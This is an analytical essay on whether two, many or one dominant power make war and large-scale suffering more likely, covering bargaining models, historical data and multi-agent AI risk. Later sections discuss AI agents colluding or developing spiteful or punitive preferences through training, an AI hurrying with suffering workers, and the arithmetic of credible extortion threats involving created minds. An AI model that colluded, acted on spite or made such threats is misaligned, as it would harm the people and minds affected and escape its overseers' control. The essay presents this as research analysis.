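Powers fight over things they can divide, but they may also disagree about a policy that affects all of them, such as whether a country may have nuclear weapons. Gallop models such a dispute among three states. Each knows the others' strength and aims and how much fighting would harm them, and all can keep their promises, so neither private information nor a commitment problem can cause a war.

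In one of Gallop's examples, three equally strong powers disagree over a policy that can be any point on a line from 0 to 1. A wants 0, B wants 0.5 and C wants 1, and each power's payoff falls by the distance between the final policy and its ideal. The winner of a war imposes its favourite policy, but fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.125, B's by 0.5 and C's by 0.1.

If A fights B alone, the average outcome is a policy of 0.25, so after adding its cost of war, A accepts any policy up to 0.375. If C fights A alone, the average outcome is 0.5, so C rejects anything below 0.4. No policy satisfies both. In a dispute between two states, both compare the proposed deal with the same war. Here, A compares it with a war against B, while C compares it with a war against A.

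A third party can also prevent this war. Suppose A and C would each join in if the other attacked B. An attack on B then leads to a three-way war with an average outcome of 0.5, which is much worse for A than fighting B alone. A will now accept policies up to 0.625, and any policy between 0.4 and 0.625 avoids war. Gallop thinks something similar happens in the Taiwan Strait, where China tolerates moderate policies because it expects the United States to intervene.

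But a threat to intervene can fail to prevent war. In another of Gallop's examples, B is three times as strong as the others and wants 0.1, so A doesn't mind much if B wins. Even if C would join the war, A accepts nothing above 0.36, while C still insists on at least 0.4. No settlement satisfies both, so the peace fails, and C's willingness to fight can turn a war between two states into a war among three. Gallop's historical example is Lebanon in 1982, where Israel wanted a friendly government and Syria wanted a client state. Syria could neither deter the Israeli invasion nor let it go unanswered.

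Such failures are rare in the model. Gallop tried 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and aims, and 75,051 of them, or about 1 percent, ended in war. In the model, then, a third party with different aims removes the guarantee of a peaceful deal but usually leaves one available. The percentage doesn't estimate how often real disputes end in war, since Gallop chose the range of values himself. He also finds that if three powers want only to divide a good among themselves, a peaceful division always exists in his model. This result depends on the assumption that each power fights for itself and cannot promise a partner part of the spoils, which prevents the coalitions that empty the core from forming.

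In these simulations, war was more common when the three states wanted very different things and less common when their strengths were unequal. The second result conflicts with Mearsheimer's view that equality among the leading powers keeps the peace because strong states are tempted to attack when power is unequal. However, he sets aside the case in which one state is far stronger than all the others, which is the case that matters most for a unipolar future.

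### Two powers or many

Scholars of international relations have mostly argued about whether two powers are safer than three or more. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two are safer, mainly because they are less likely to miscalculate. A state with only one serious rival can watch it closely and doesn't have to guess who will join the other side. Waltz (2000) repeated that uncertainty about the relative strength of states multiplies as their number grows, and that it is hard to estimate how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together.

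As the number of powers increases, the number of ways they might respond to an attack grows very quickly. If one of five powers considers attacking another, each of the remaining three might help the attacker, help the victim or stay out, which makes 27 combinations. With ten powers there are 6,561. According to Mearsheimer, Germany twice misjudged how other powers would respond. Before 1914 it was unsure whether Britain would oppose it, and in 1939 it hoped that Britain and France would stand aside while it conquered Poland. It did not foresee either time that the United States would eventually fight.

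Mearsheimer adds that two rivals have time to learn where the limits are, whereas shifting alliances keep changing the rules, and a former friend may become an enemy with whom no limits have been settled. Two powers also have to match each other with their own arms, which he thinks works better than relying on allies, who may be far away or may not come.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, drew the opposite conclusion, partly from the same count of pairs. Each additional pair of states can quarrel, but it can also trade or cooperate. Two states that dispute a border may need each other against a third, and such cross-cutting ties make the world less likely to split into two hostile camps.

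They also argued that a state needs to devote a certain share of its attention to a rival before it slides into an armed conflict with it. If *n* powers spread their attention evenly, each rival gets

$$\frac{1}{n-1}$$

Two powers give each other their full attention, but if there are five, each divides its attention among four rivals, so each rival gets a quarter. The table shows the chance of at least one war, assuming that wars are independent and that the risk is 1 percent for a pair that gives each other full attention. How much adding powers reduces the chance of war depends on how steeply the risk for each pair falls as attention falls.

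| Powers | Attention per rival | Risk per pair stays at 1% | Risk per pair proportional to attention | Risk per pair proportional to attention squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 5 | 25% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.62% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% | 4.9% | 0.55% |

If the risk of war between two powers is proportional to the attention they pay each other, more powers still mean more wars in total, but only because there are more powers to fight them. Each power can expect to fight the same number of wars however many rivals it has, because doubling the number of rivals halves the danger from each. If the risk is proportional to the square of that attention, adding powers lowers the chance that there is any war at all.

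Nobody has shown that either curve is right, and it is doubtful that governments spread their attention evenly, as the curves assume. A government that fears one neighbour more than the others can concentrate on it, and a crisis draws attention to the rival involved. Divided attention may therefore prevent some crises from starting but do little to stop a crisis that has begun.

Uncertainty doesn't clearly favour either side of the dispute. It can lead a state to attack because it wrongly expects the victim's friends to stay away, or to hold back because it can't rule out that they will come. Gallop points out that when no deal would satisfy all three states in his model, a false belief may be all that keeps them at peace, such as one state overestimating the moderate state's strength. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) emphasises the danger of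 uncertainty, because leaders in a crisis have to predict how third parties will respond, and two rivals are more likely to fight if their predictions are inconsistent.

The disagreement is also partly about what stability means. For Deutsch and Singer, a stable system is one in which large wars are unlikely, most states survive and no single nation becomes dominant. A peaceful transition to a single power would count as a failure by this definition, even if no war followed. Monteiro notes that Waltz later admitted confusing peace with stability in his 1964 article. How long a system lasts is different from how often its members fight wars.

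In Deutsch and Singer's model, both multipolar and tight bipolar systems eventually destroy themselves, but the bipolar ones are substantially less stable. They hoped that a shift towards more powers in the 1960s would give humanity time to find a more dependable order, as long as nuclear weapons did not spread too quickly. Mearsheimer conceded in 1990 that no study had settled the matter and that his case rested mainly on deduction.

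### Being dragged into a war and leaving it to others

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder's *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) describes two opposite ways that alliances can fail. In a chain gang, states tie themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless member drags the others into war. When states pass the buck, each leaves it to others to resist an aggressor. Christensen and Snyder argued that leaders follow an ally into war when they think attackers have the advantage, because they fear the ally could fall quickly and leave them exposed. If leaders think defence is easy, they expect to have time and let others fight first.

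European states made different mistakes before the two world wars. In 1914, a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in their allies within days. In the 1930s, Britain and France each tried to leave the job of deterring Germany to the other. The Soviet Union hoped its pact with Hitler would send the German armies west and bog them down there, and several smaller states stood aside because they didn't expect to be attacked. Mearsheimer thinks an efficient coalition might have deterred Germany before both wars, but one formed only after the fighting had started.

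A stronger commitment to allies would have helped in the 1930s but could have made things worse in 1914. Gallop's model has the same trade-off. If allies gain an advantage beyond their combined strength by fighting together, wars become less likely but involve more states when they happen. The risk of war disappears only if the advantage is very large. An alliance can therefore reduce the number of wars and still increase the suffering they cause.

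### What additional powers can prevent

Additional powers can also help two rivals solve the problems that lead rational states to fight. One of them can act as a mediator, passing on information that neither rival would believe if it came directly from the other. The mediator has to be credible, because a rival that is reluctant to fight has as much reason to exaggerate its toughness to a mediator as to its opponent.

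A guarantor can help with commitment problems. In the earlier example of preventive war, B couldn't credibly promise to settle for 0.45 of the second prize, because it could later get 0.6 by fighting. If a third power could credibly threaten to make B lose more than 0.15 for breaking the deal, B would have no reason to break it and A would have no reason to attack. But the guarantor must be strong enough to punish B and must still care about the deal if B breaks it. It must also be willing to protect A rather than join B and take A's share.

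In a world of two powers, usually nobody can play this role. Smaller states can carry messages and suggest terms, but they cannot punish a power that nobody can coerce without unacceptable losses, and no third power can tip the balance against an aggressor. So the two powers are safer from coalitions but have less help when their relationship deteriorates.

### From five powers to two, and from two to one

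If five powers of equal size combine into two, also of equal size, the number of pairs that could go to war falls from ten to one. But a war between the remaining two would involve all of the world's resources, up from 40 percent for a war between two of the five.

If each of the ten pairs among the five powers had a 1 percent risk of war, the expected share of the world at war would be 4 percent, ignoring any spread. With only two powers left, the expected share equals the risk of war between them, so the change helps only if that risk is below 4 percent. The risk could be higher because the two powers give each other their full attention and have nobody to mediate. If a war involving the whole world causes five times as much suffering as a war between two of the five powers, the break-even risk drops to 2 percent.

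Combining powers may also move conflicts instead of ending them. Former rivals can still fight a civil war inside the state they now share.

Going from two powers to one removes the last rivalry between powers, so there is none left that could become more dangerous as a result. This is the strongest part of the case for a singleton, and it doesn't depend on whether Waltz or Deutsch and Singer were right, since they disagreed about whether two powers are safer than many. But the argument holds only if nobody else can resist the single power. A hegemon among armed states still has opponents, and they may form a coalition against it.

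The risk of war therefore need not fall steadily with the number of powers. Going from four powers to three could raise it by leaving the victim of a coalition without an ally, going from three to two could lower it, and only going from two to one removes war between powers altogether. Someone who pushes the world towards a single power but gets only part of the way might leave it at greater risk of war.

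## Evidence from wars between states and from experiments

Theorists disagree about the answer, so researchers have looked for it in past wars. In most of their studies, they test whether the great powers fought less when they were about equally strong or when one or two of them held most of the power. Experiments provide a different sort of evidence because an experimenter can add a player to a game without changing anything else.

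### Opposite results in two centuries

In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey studied the major powers from 1820 to 1965. They measured how unequally these states shared their combined capabilities, such as population, industry and armed forces. If *n* is the number of major powers and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of state *i*, their index of concentration is

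$$CON = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i s_i^2 - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}$$

The index is 0 if all the powers are equally strong and 1 if one of them has everything. The study compared this index with the amount of war the major powers fought, measured in nation-months, so a war in which three powers fight for a year counts as 36.

The results for the two centuries contradict each other. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) summarises them as showing that an even distribution of power was more stable in the nineteenth century and a preponderance of power was more stable in the twentieth. The relationship may really have changed, or there may never have been much of one. Readings taken every five years give fewer than 20 data points per century, and two world wars account for most of the twentieth century's nation-months of war. Power was least concentrated around 1900 and just before the Second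 World War, and far more concentrated early in the Cold War. The twentieth-century result may therefore reflect little more than the difference between the decades before 1945 and those after it.

Researchers who rely on this index alone also can't tell two equal rivals from one dominant state, which is the distinction that matters most here. If two of five major powers each hold half of all capabilities, the index is 0.61. It is also 0.61 if one power holds 69 percent and the other four hold just under 8 percent each.

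### Strong states and tight alliances

Some of the disagreement about bipolarity comes from using the word for both the distribution of power and the pattern of alliances, which Wayman separated in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). Power is bipolar if two hostile states are much stronger than the rest, and alliances are bipolar if most states belong to one of two hostile camps. During the Second World War, for example, alliances were bipolar but power was not, because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all depended on one another.

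Wayman used data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, which numbered between four and eight. To measure the distribution of power, he calculated the two strongest states' share of the group's capabilities, and he called the system bipolar when that share was above 50 percent. To measure alliances, he counted each set of states with mutual defence pacts as a single pole and divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. If three of five powers have pacts with one another and the other two have none, there are three poles and the result is 0.6. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

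By Wayman's measure, power was multipolar 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the wars involving major powers broke out in those years. That difference is too small to mean anything. The wars differed more in size. Three quarters of those that began under multipolar power were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began under bipolar power were small. Other cut-offs weaken this contrast but don't reverse it.

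This is the older finding most relevant to extreme suffering, because the largest wars do most of the harm. It suggests that counting wars alone could miss the main advantage of having two powers, but it depends heavily on the two world wars.

The results for alliances again differ by century. In the twentieth century, less war followed when alliances became less bipolar, with a correlation of −0.56 between the changes in the two. In the nineteenth, more war tended to follow when alliances loosened. Wayman suggests that growing hostility may have caused both the loosening and the wars, because states that expected a war left their alliances to keep their options open. He had no data to test this.

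Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had found the opposite for the twentieth century, with more war when more pairs of alliance groups could come into conflict. But he counted groups among all states, not only the major powers. His figures for 1960 include a group consisting of Finland and Mongolia, which adds as many pairs as NATO does. The 1950s were among the most multipolar decades by his count, but the most bipolar since Napoleon by Wayman's. Both measures are defensible, but researchers are unlikely to agree on whether bipolarity is safe if they can't agree on whether the early Cold War was bipolar.

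### A hump in the middle

Later studies did not resolve this. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found that an even distribution of power was more stable, while Woosang Kim and William Moul each found the opposite. Zeev Maoz found no significant relationship, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman.

Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, offered a way to reconcile some of these results. He found an inverted U, with wars most common at intermediate concentrations of power and rarest when power was either very evenly spread or highly concentrated. Researchers could therefore conclude that concentration causes war if their data come mostly from periods of low to intermediate concentration, or that it prevents war if their data come mostly from periods of intermediate to high concentration. Mansfield also split concentration into the number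 of major powers and the inequality among them. Both mattered, but the effect of each depended on the level of the other, so the effect of losing one power may vary from case to case.

If the hump is real, moving towards a single power could make war more frequent before making it less so. This would fit the theoretical reasons why the risk need not fall steadily with the number of powers. But Mansfield's curve describes how often wars start, not how much harm they do. He also published it in 1992, when the world had barely begun to have one predominant state, so extending it to a singleton would go far beyond the data.

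Powell proposed a different explanation for the conflicting results. In his model, two states bargain over territory, and each is unsure how willing the other is to fight. The risk of war depends on the gap between what a state already has and what it could expect to get by force. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. If A already holds 0.85 of the territory, neither side has a reason to fight, even though power is very unequal. If A and B are equally strong but A holds 0.8, war is worth 0.4 to B, twice what it has, so equal power is more dangerous in this case.

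Studies that measure power but not how resources are divided could therefore find almost any pattern. The model implies that if one actor suddenly became much stronger, the danger would come from the mismatch between its new strength and the old division of resources, and would last until that division changed to match.

States of similar strength may also have other things in common that lead them to fight. In *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, Gibler points out that states tend to join the international system in geographic clusters, so neighbours often develop under similar conditions, and differences in strength between them change little over time. Once he accounts for those conditions, equality between two states is no longer statistically related to the start of military disputes from 1816 to 2001. Equally strong neighbours may fight mainly because of how and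 when they became states, rather than because they are equally strong.

### Europe before 1559

Waltz's case for bipolarity relied on comparing the multipolar systems before the two world wars with the Cold War. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, objected that Waltz used too few cases and had not considered other explanations for the different amounts of war. He studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, which was multipolar until 1521 and bipolar afterwards, and found about the same level of instability in both periods. He thought the balance between attack and defence (how easily an attacker can overcome a defender) deserved more attention than the number of powers.

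The sixteenth century is a useful comparison because nobody had nuclear weapons. If bipolarity alone were enough to bring peace, Europe should have been more peaceful after 1521 than it was. But this evidence covers only one region and one change of system. In *Polarity and International Stability*, a later exchange with Hopf, Manus Midlarsky proposed a relationship between polarity and war that he thought could explain both Hopf's result and the increase in conflict in the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries, when Europe was multipolar. That relationship is hard to test with only three periods because it is flexible enough to fit all of them.

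### Was American predominance peaceful?

The years after the Cold War come closest to a test of unipolarity, though only under a hegemon. Wohlforth (1999) predicted in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that US dominance would be durable and peaceful, provided the United States stayed involved in world affairs. The paper argued that no other state could hope to defeat the United States, so there would be no contest over who leads the system. The United States would also have the means and the motive to maintain institutions that calm regional disputes, and weaker states would usually do better by siding with it than by opposing it.

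Monteiro disagreed, citing the record of the United States. In the 22 years after 1989, it fought four wars against other states, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war in 13 of those years, or 59 percent. By the count Monteiro uses, it had been at war in 33 of the 213 years before 1989, or about 15 percent.

He accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that unipolarity makes other wars more likely, and that the type of war depends on what the strongest state does. If it tries to preserve or improve its position, it comes into conflict with states that resist it. Weak states are especially vulnerable because they cannot deter the United States and have no rival great power to protect them. If the strongest state withdraws instead, the others may fight among themselves.

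In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) praised this theory but rejected the claim that the period was warlike. He argued that the world after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war in a given year, or the chance that a given person dies in organised violence between groups. He also noted that well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from the long campaigns against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, after the wars between states were over. He found it unclear how the global distribution of power could explain those campaigns.

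Wohlforth has the stronger argument about measurement. Monteiro used the percentage of years that great powers spend at war, which in a unipolar system reflects only one state's record. If two other countries had also counted as great powers and had not fought in those 22 years, the figure would drop from 59 percent to about 20 percent, even though the wars would be the same. A measure of suffering should also give more weight to a war that kills millions than to one that kills thousands.

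But American predominance did not necessarily cause the peace that accompanied it. Wohlforth conceded that his original argument did not fully explain why the other major powers fought each other so little, and that a full explanation would have to include the American decision to provide security in important regions. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), in *Unipolarity, status competition, and great power war*, acknowledge that many scholars doubt that unipolarity caused the low level of military competition among major powers. The theories of Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right about the wars they cover, since a hegemon may prevent large wars between strong states and also start smaller ones against weak states.

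### The rise in conflict since then

The world has become more violent since that exchange. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), eight of them were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year.

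The eight conflicts included the war between Russia and Ukraine and fighting between Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists the other three as Israel's conflicts in Syria and Yemen and the American and British campaign against the Houthis. The remaining 57 were within states, between governments and rebel groups.

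| Organised violence in 2025 | Number of conflicts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | 1 | at least 94,700 |
| All other conflicts involving a state | 64 | about 58,000 |
| Conflicts with no state involved | 75 | about 14,500 |
| One-sided violence against civilians | – | about 76,500 |

The program put the total at about 244,600 deaths. Conflicts between states made up an eighth of the conflicts involving a state, but one of them caused about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths. Most of the deaths from one-sided violence came from the war in Sudan, an internal conflict. The figure for the other 64 conflicts is the roughly 153,000 battle deaths that *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) reports for all conflicts involving a state, minus the deaths from that one conflict between states.

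According to the news site Lebanon24, Therese Pettersson, who leads the Uppsala project, attributed the increase partly to a shift towards a more multipolar world in which the United States no longer acts so clearly as a global policeman. She also attributed it to diplomacy and mediation becoming less effective. But she warned against blaming the trend on any one American government, since violence had been rising for a long time.

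This rise gives some support to Wohlforth's view that American involvement kept conflict down. The evidence would be stronger if there were agreement on when unipolarity ended, or whether it has. Most of these conflicts were not between the strongest states. India and Pakistan, for example, count as powers only by the looser test. A theory about great powers also explains little about the 57 internal conflicts. Even a world with no rivalry between powers could therefore contain a great deal of organised violence.

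### Too few systems to compare

A simple calculation shows how little a few decades of peace can prove. Two general wars among the great powers, the world wars, began in the 130 years between 1815 and 1945. Suppose such wars start at random at that average rate. The chance of seeing none in the 45 years after 1945 is then

$$e^{-45 \times 2/130} \approx 0.5$$

Even if bipolarity did nothing to prevent a third world war, the probability of the Cold War passing without one would have been about 50 percent. That probability would fall to 5 percent only after almost 200 years without such a war. The period since 1991 is shorter than the Cold War, so it is even less informative.

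Smaller wars between great powers were more common before 1945, so their decline is better evidence that something changed. But nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as bipolarity. Wayman illustrates bipolar power with the ability of both superpowers to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of there being two powers from the effect of their weapons. The United States and Russia had also avoided war with each other since 1789, long before either was a superpower, so bipolarity cannot explain the earlier peace between them.

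The number of powers is also uncertain. Singer and his colleagues relied on the judgement of diplomatic historians to decide which states were major powers, and different scholars' lists agree only for short periods. These decisions can matter a great deal because there are so few cases. If China was already a great power in 1950, the Korean War was a war between great powers during the supposed bipolar peace.

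The last gap is that no singleton has ever existed, and no statistical technique can fix that. Ancient Rome and China ruled large territories, but other states and peoples lay beyond their reach. Every international system in these studies contained several independent armed states. We can therefore learn something from the data about moving from five powers to two, and a little about life under a hegemon, but not how often a singleton would face rebellion or break apart.

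They also cover states that took years to build up their forces and could usually survive a lost battle. Very powerful future actors might grow faster or be able to disable a rival in a single attack, and either would worsen commitment problems. Other differences could help, such as better ways to verify what a rival is doing. A historical correlation is therefore poor evidence about how often such actors would fight. The mechanisms behind it, such as the motive for preventive war, may be more likely to persist.

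### Restraint among two to five firms

Experiments avoid the problem of few cases because researchers can run the same game many times. In the well-known economics paper *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had people play firms that each decide how much of a product to make. If all the firms limit production, the price stays high and they earn the most together. But each can earn more by secretly producing extra while the others hold back, just as a state may gain by arming while its rivals show restraint.

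With two firms, the experimenters found some tacit cooperation, meaning that players restrained themselves without an explicit agreement. With three, output was close to what theory predicts for firms that look after only themselves. Markets with four or five firms never showed tacit cooperation, and some became very competitive.

Part of the reason is that cheating becomes more tempting as the number of firms grows. Take the standard model, in which the price falls in a straight line as total output rises and all firms have the same constant costs. If *n* firms share the highest possible joint profit equally, a firm that cheats for one round multiplies its own profit by

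$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{4n}$$

If the others respond by giving up restraint for good, cooperation can last only when firms care enough about future profits. The last column of the table shows the smallest value a firm must place on a unit of profit in the next round, relative to a unit today.

| Firms | Extra profit from cheating once | Minimum value of next round's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.53 |
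| 3 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.64 |

The temptation increases more than sixfold between two firms and five, but the patience needed to resist it rises only modestly, so very patient firms could in theory cooperate in any of these markets. They rarely do so in larger groups, and the reason may have more to do with trust than with patience. If each firm independently holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two firms and 59 percent with five.

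This evidence supports the view that restraint is easier between two rivals than among many. It applies most directly to arms races and other situations where each side gains a little by defecting and the others can respond later. It is much weaker evidence about war, because no firm in the experiment could destroy another and so escape punishment. Real powers can also talk, sign treaties and inspect each other.

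Cooperation in the experiment would also have harmed customers, who pay more when firms hold back output. Two powers might similarly keep the peace with each other by agreeing to ignore what each does to weaker groups, which would reduce suffering from conflict but not necessarily suffering overall.

### Counting AI agents

AI systems could make such experiments much more relevant, since they can play thousands of games and may one day be among the powerful actors themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents might fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate when people would rather they competed, as in a market (collusion). The players in the game of Chicken want different outcomes,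 so a crash between them would count as conflict under this scheme, although Clifton would call it miscoordination.

Two of the risk factors they list, private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments, match the causes of war between rational states. Others have no close counterpart in the older literature. For example, agents that keep adapting to one another can get caught in feedback loops, and a small change in how a network of agents is connected can alter the whole group's behaviour.

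Hammond and colleagues also argue that making each AI system faithful to its owner would not be enough to prevent conflict, because the owners may have opposing interests. Two governments could, for example, fight a war using perfectly obedient systems. They argue that testing each system separately, which they describe as the usual practice at the time, would not be enough either.

All this makes the parties harder to count. A developer that has trained a system can run millions of copies of it. Those copies might work for one owner and behave like a single power, or they might represent many owners with conflicting aims. Copies of the same model may also share the same weaknesses and fail together, so adding more of them does not necessarily provide independent checks. Hammond and colleagues also consider whether a group of agents could develop goals that none of its members has, in which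 case the group could amount to a single power without anyone having planned it.

An experiment that compares two agents with ten could therefore be misleading. If all ten are copies of one model, they may predict one another more easily than systems from competing developers would. If each added agent brings its own resources, the total at stake grows with the number of agents, and the experimenter can't tell which change affected the result. A better test would divide a fixed amount of resources among different numbers of agents, use models with different training, and record both how often bargaining fails and how much the agents lose when it does. It would also let one agent permanently eliminate another in one version, since this possibility is the biggest difference between war and the games with firms.

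The risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* do not by themselves favour a world with one dominant AI system. Hammond and colleagues deliberately left out dangers that would arise in much the same way with a single system, and they say little about the benefits of having many systems, such as wider access and greater robustness. A list of what can go wrong among several agents has to be longer than a list for one, because a lone agent has no others to fight, misunderstand or collude with, but the length of the list does not measure how much harm a lone agent might do.

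## How conflict turns into large-scale suffering

A war that kills everyone may cause less suffering than a war with survivors. If every person on Earth died within a day, the suffering would be terrible but brief. Bargaining theory measures what a war destroys, but destroyed resources cannot support any minds, including suffering ones. Conflict can cause astronomical suffering only if the fighting, or the fear of it, leads someone to create or sustain vast numbers of suffering minds.

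Conflict could lead to large-scale suffering in four ways. Suffering may be a by-product of fighting, or a power may inflict it to carry out a threat. Competition may also favour agents that want revenge or enjoy harm, or it may drive out those that spend resources on the welfare of others. Each has some precedent among people. They could cause suffering on an astronomical scale only if there are digital minds that can suffer or if many planets are settled, and both are conjecture.

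### By-products of fighting

Armies have always caused suffering that did nothing to help them win, such as the deaths of refugees and the spread of disease through camps. Such harm mostly fades after the war, and it only affects people within reach of the fighting. Suffering inside a simulation would not have these limits. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, suggests that an AI system planning a war might simulate enormous numbers of possible battles in fine detail, much as game-playing programs look ahead through possible moves. If the simulated soldiers felt pain, the simulations could contain more suffering than a real war, even if no war followed.

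Powers at war also need workers. Tomasik worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer themselves. Sotala and Gloor explain that somebody might build them because pain, which seems to have evolved to guide behaviour, may be the simplest way to make a robot avoid damage. They also cite a psychological theory in which fear and anger prompt specific responses, such as escape or attack, while joy leads to play and exploration, which build an individual's own skills and resources. A power that wanted obedient workers might therefore find fear more useful than joy.

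Even an agent that dislikes suffering might cause it to save time. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian AI system that believes every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. The system might use workers that suffer rather than take the time to develop painless ones. A power that fears falling behind a rival has a similar reason to hurry.

For this to cause astronomical suffering, painful minds must be cheaper or quicker to build than painless ones, and the powers must devote a great deal of computing to war. DiGiovanni points out that such an outcome is unlikely by default if working minds that hardly suffer are very easy to design. Nobody knows how easy they are to design. Pain is useful to animals, but we can't infer from this that an engineer would need it to make a mind work.

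The number of powers has no clear effect here. If each power spends a fixed share of its resources on preparing for war, the total is the same for two powers as for ten. More powers would give each planner more possible responses to simulate, but with only two, each can concentrate on the other.

A single power has no rival to simulate, although Tomasik mentions Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that it might still fear competition from extraterrestrials. That fear could push it to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals. It might also run painful simulations for science, but conflict would not be the cause.

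### Threats, and why anyone would carry them out

A threat works best when it targets something the victim cares about. Besieging armies often offered to spare a town if it surrendered, and sacked it if it held out. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice has no wish to see animals suffer, but because Bob cares, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. She could similarly pressure a power that cares about digital minds by threatening to create miserable ones.

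Alice's reasons for carrying out the threat are less obvious. Once Bob has refused, harming the animals would only make her worse off. If Bob expects her to realize this, he can ignore her. But Alice may have committed in advance to carrying out the threat, or she may want other targets to take her seriously, as besieging armies did when they sacked one town to frighten the next.

Suppose Alice has bound herself. Bob yields with probability *q*, which gains her *G*, and if he refuses, carrying out the threat costs her *k*. On average she gains from making the threat if

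$$qG > (1-q)k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{k}{G+k}$$

Suppose Alice threatens Bob to win a concession. If she gains 10 when he yields and loses 1 when she carries out the threat, she benefits on average as long as he yields more than once in 11 times. She can therefore rationally make a threat that she expects to carry out nine times out of ten, even though she will regret it each time Bob refuses. When she loses less by causing suffering, she can gain from threatening more stubborn targets.

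Bob's best defence is to convince Alice that he never yields, because then she has no reason to threaten him. But he has to convince her before she commits to the threat. If both commit at once, as in a commitment race, she carries it out. Some researchers hope to redirect such threats towards something harmless, which they call a surrogate goal.

Forethought warns that executed threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they use only a small fraction of its resources. This could happen if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, or if some bad things take far fewer resources to create. Even if neither is true, the suffering could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a star can support 10^25 minds. If so, a thousandth of one star's capacity is enough for 10^22 suffering minds, more than a trillion times the number of people alive today.

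Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. It is also unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Forethought acknowledges that it has not looked into threats closely and that little has been published about them, partly because knowledge of the subject can make threats more likely. Extortion has many precedents, but the idea that one power would create minds in order to torment them is conjecture.

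With fewer powers, there are fewer possible targets, but each has more to give up. Suppose a target can concede a tenth of its resources, and carrying out a threat uses up half a percent of the world's resources whatever the target's size. With ten equal powers, a concession is worth 1 percent of the world's resources, so a threat is worth making only if the target gives in more than a third of the time. With two, the concession is worth 5 percent, and the target needs to give in only a little more than one time in 11. This difference disappears if the resources needed to carry out a threat grow in proportion to the target. In a world of ten, however, the other eight might punish a power that makes such threats, because any of them could be the next target. A single power has no equal to extort, and it could forbid its subjects from extorting one another.

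### Preferences for revenge and harm

An agent that wants to hurt its opponent doesn't need any other reason to carry out a threat. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) counts general ill will, vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as forms of spite.

Competition may favour spite because being spiteful can benefit an agent. If others know that an agent will fight even when fighting harms it, they give way to it. A training process that rewards success can therefore produce an agent with a real desire to harm others. Scoring agents against one another or training them to copy human behaviour could also produce spite. Training may also fail to correct punishments that are far too harsh. Suppose a group of AI systems learns to punish any betrayal forever. If this deters all betrayal during training, the systems never carry out the punishment and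 so never learn that it is excessive. A single misunderstanding after training could then trigger it.

Some humans have these preferences, though the evidence is mixed on how common they are. The 2024 study *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spiteful acts as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. Macé and colleagues think few people have a general preference for doing great harm to others. Both may be right, since someone who gives up a little money to annoy a stranger in a game would not necessarily ruin themselves to do so. A desire for revenge is much more common. According to a review that Macé and colleagues cite, people do not seem to think about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that would not deter anyone.

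Group hatred has caused the most damage. Macé and colleagues believe it played a large role in historical genocides and war crimes. Althaus adds in *David Althaus's Shortform* that most fanatical ideologies call for excessive retribution, such as concentration camps, the Gulag or hell, and that fanatics may count most of humanity among the wrongdoers. Many believers have thought that sinners deserve eternal torment, so some people see no upper limit to the punishment others deserve. No human ruler has been able to inflict such punishment, but a ruler who controlled digital minds might be able to.

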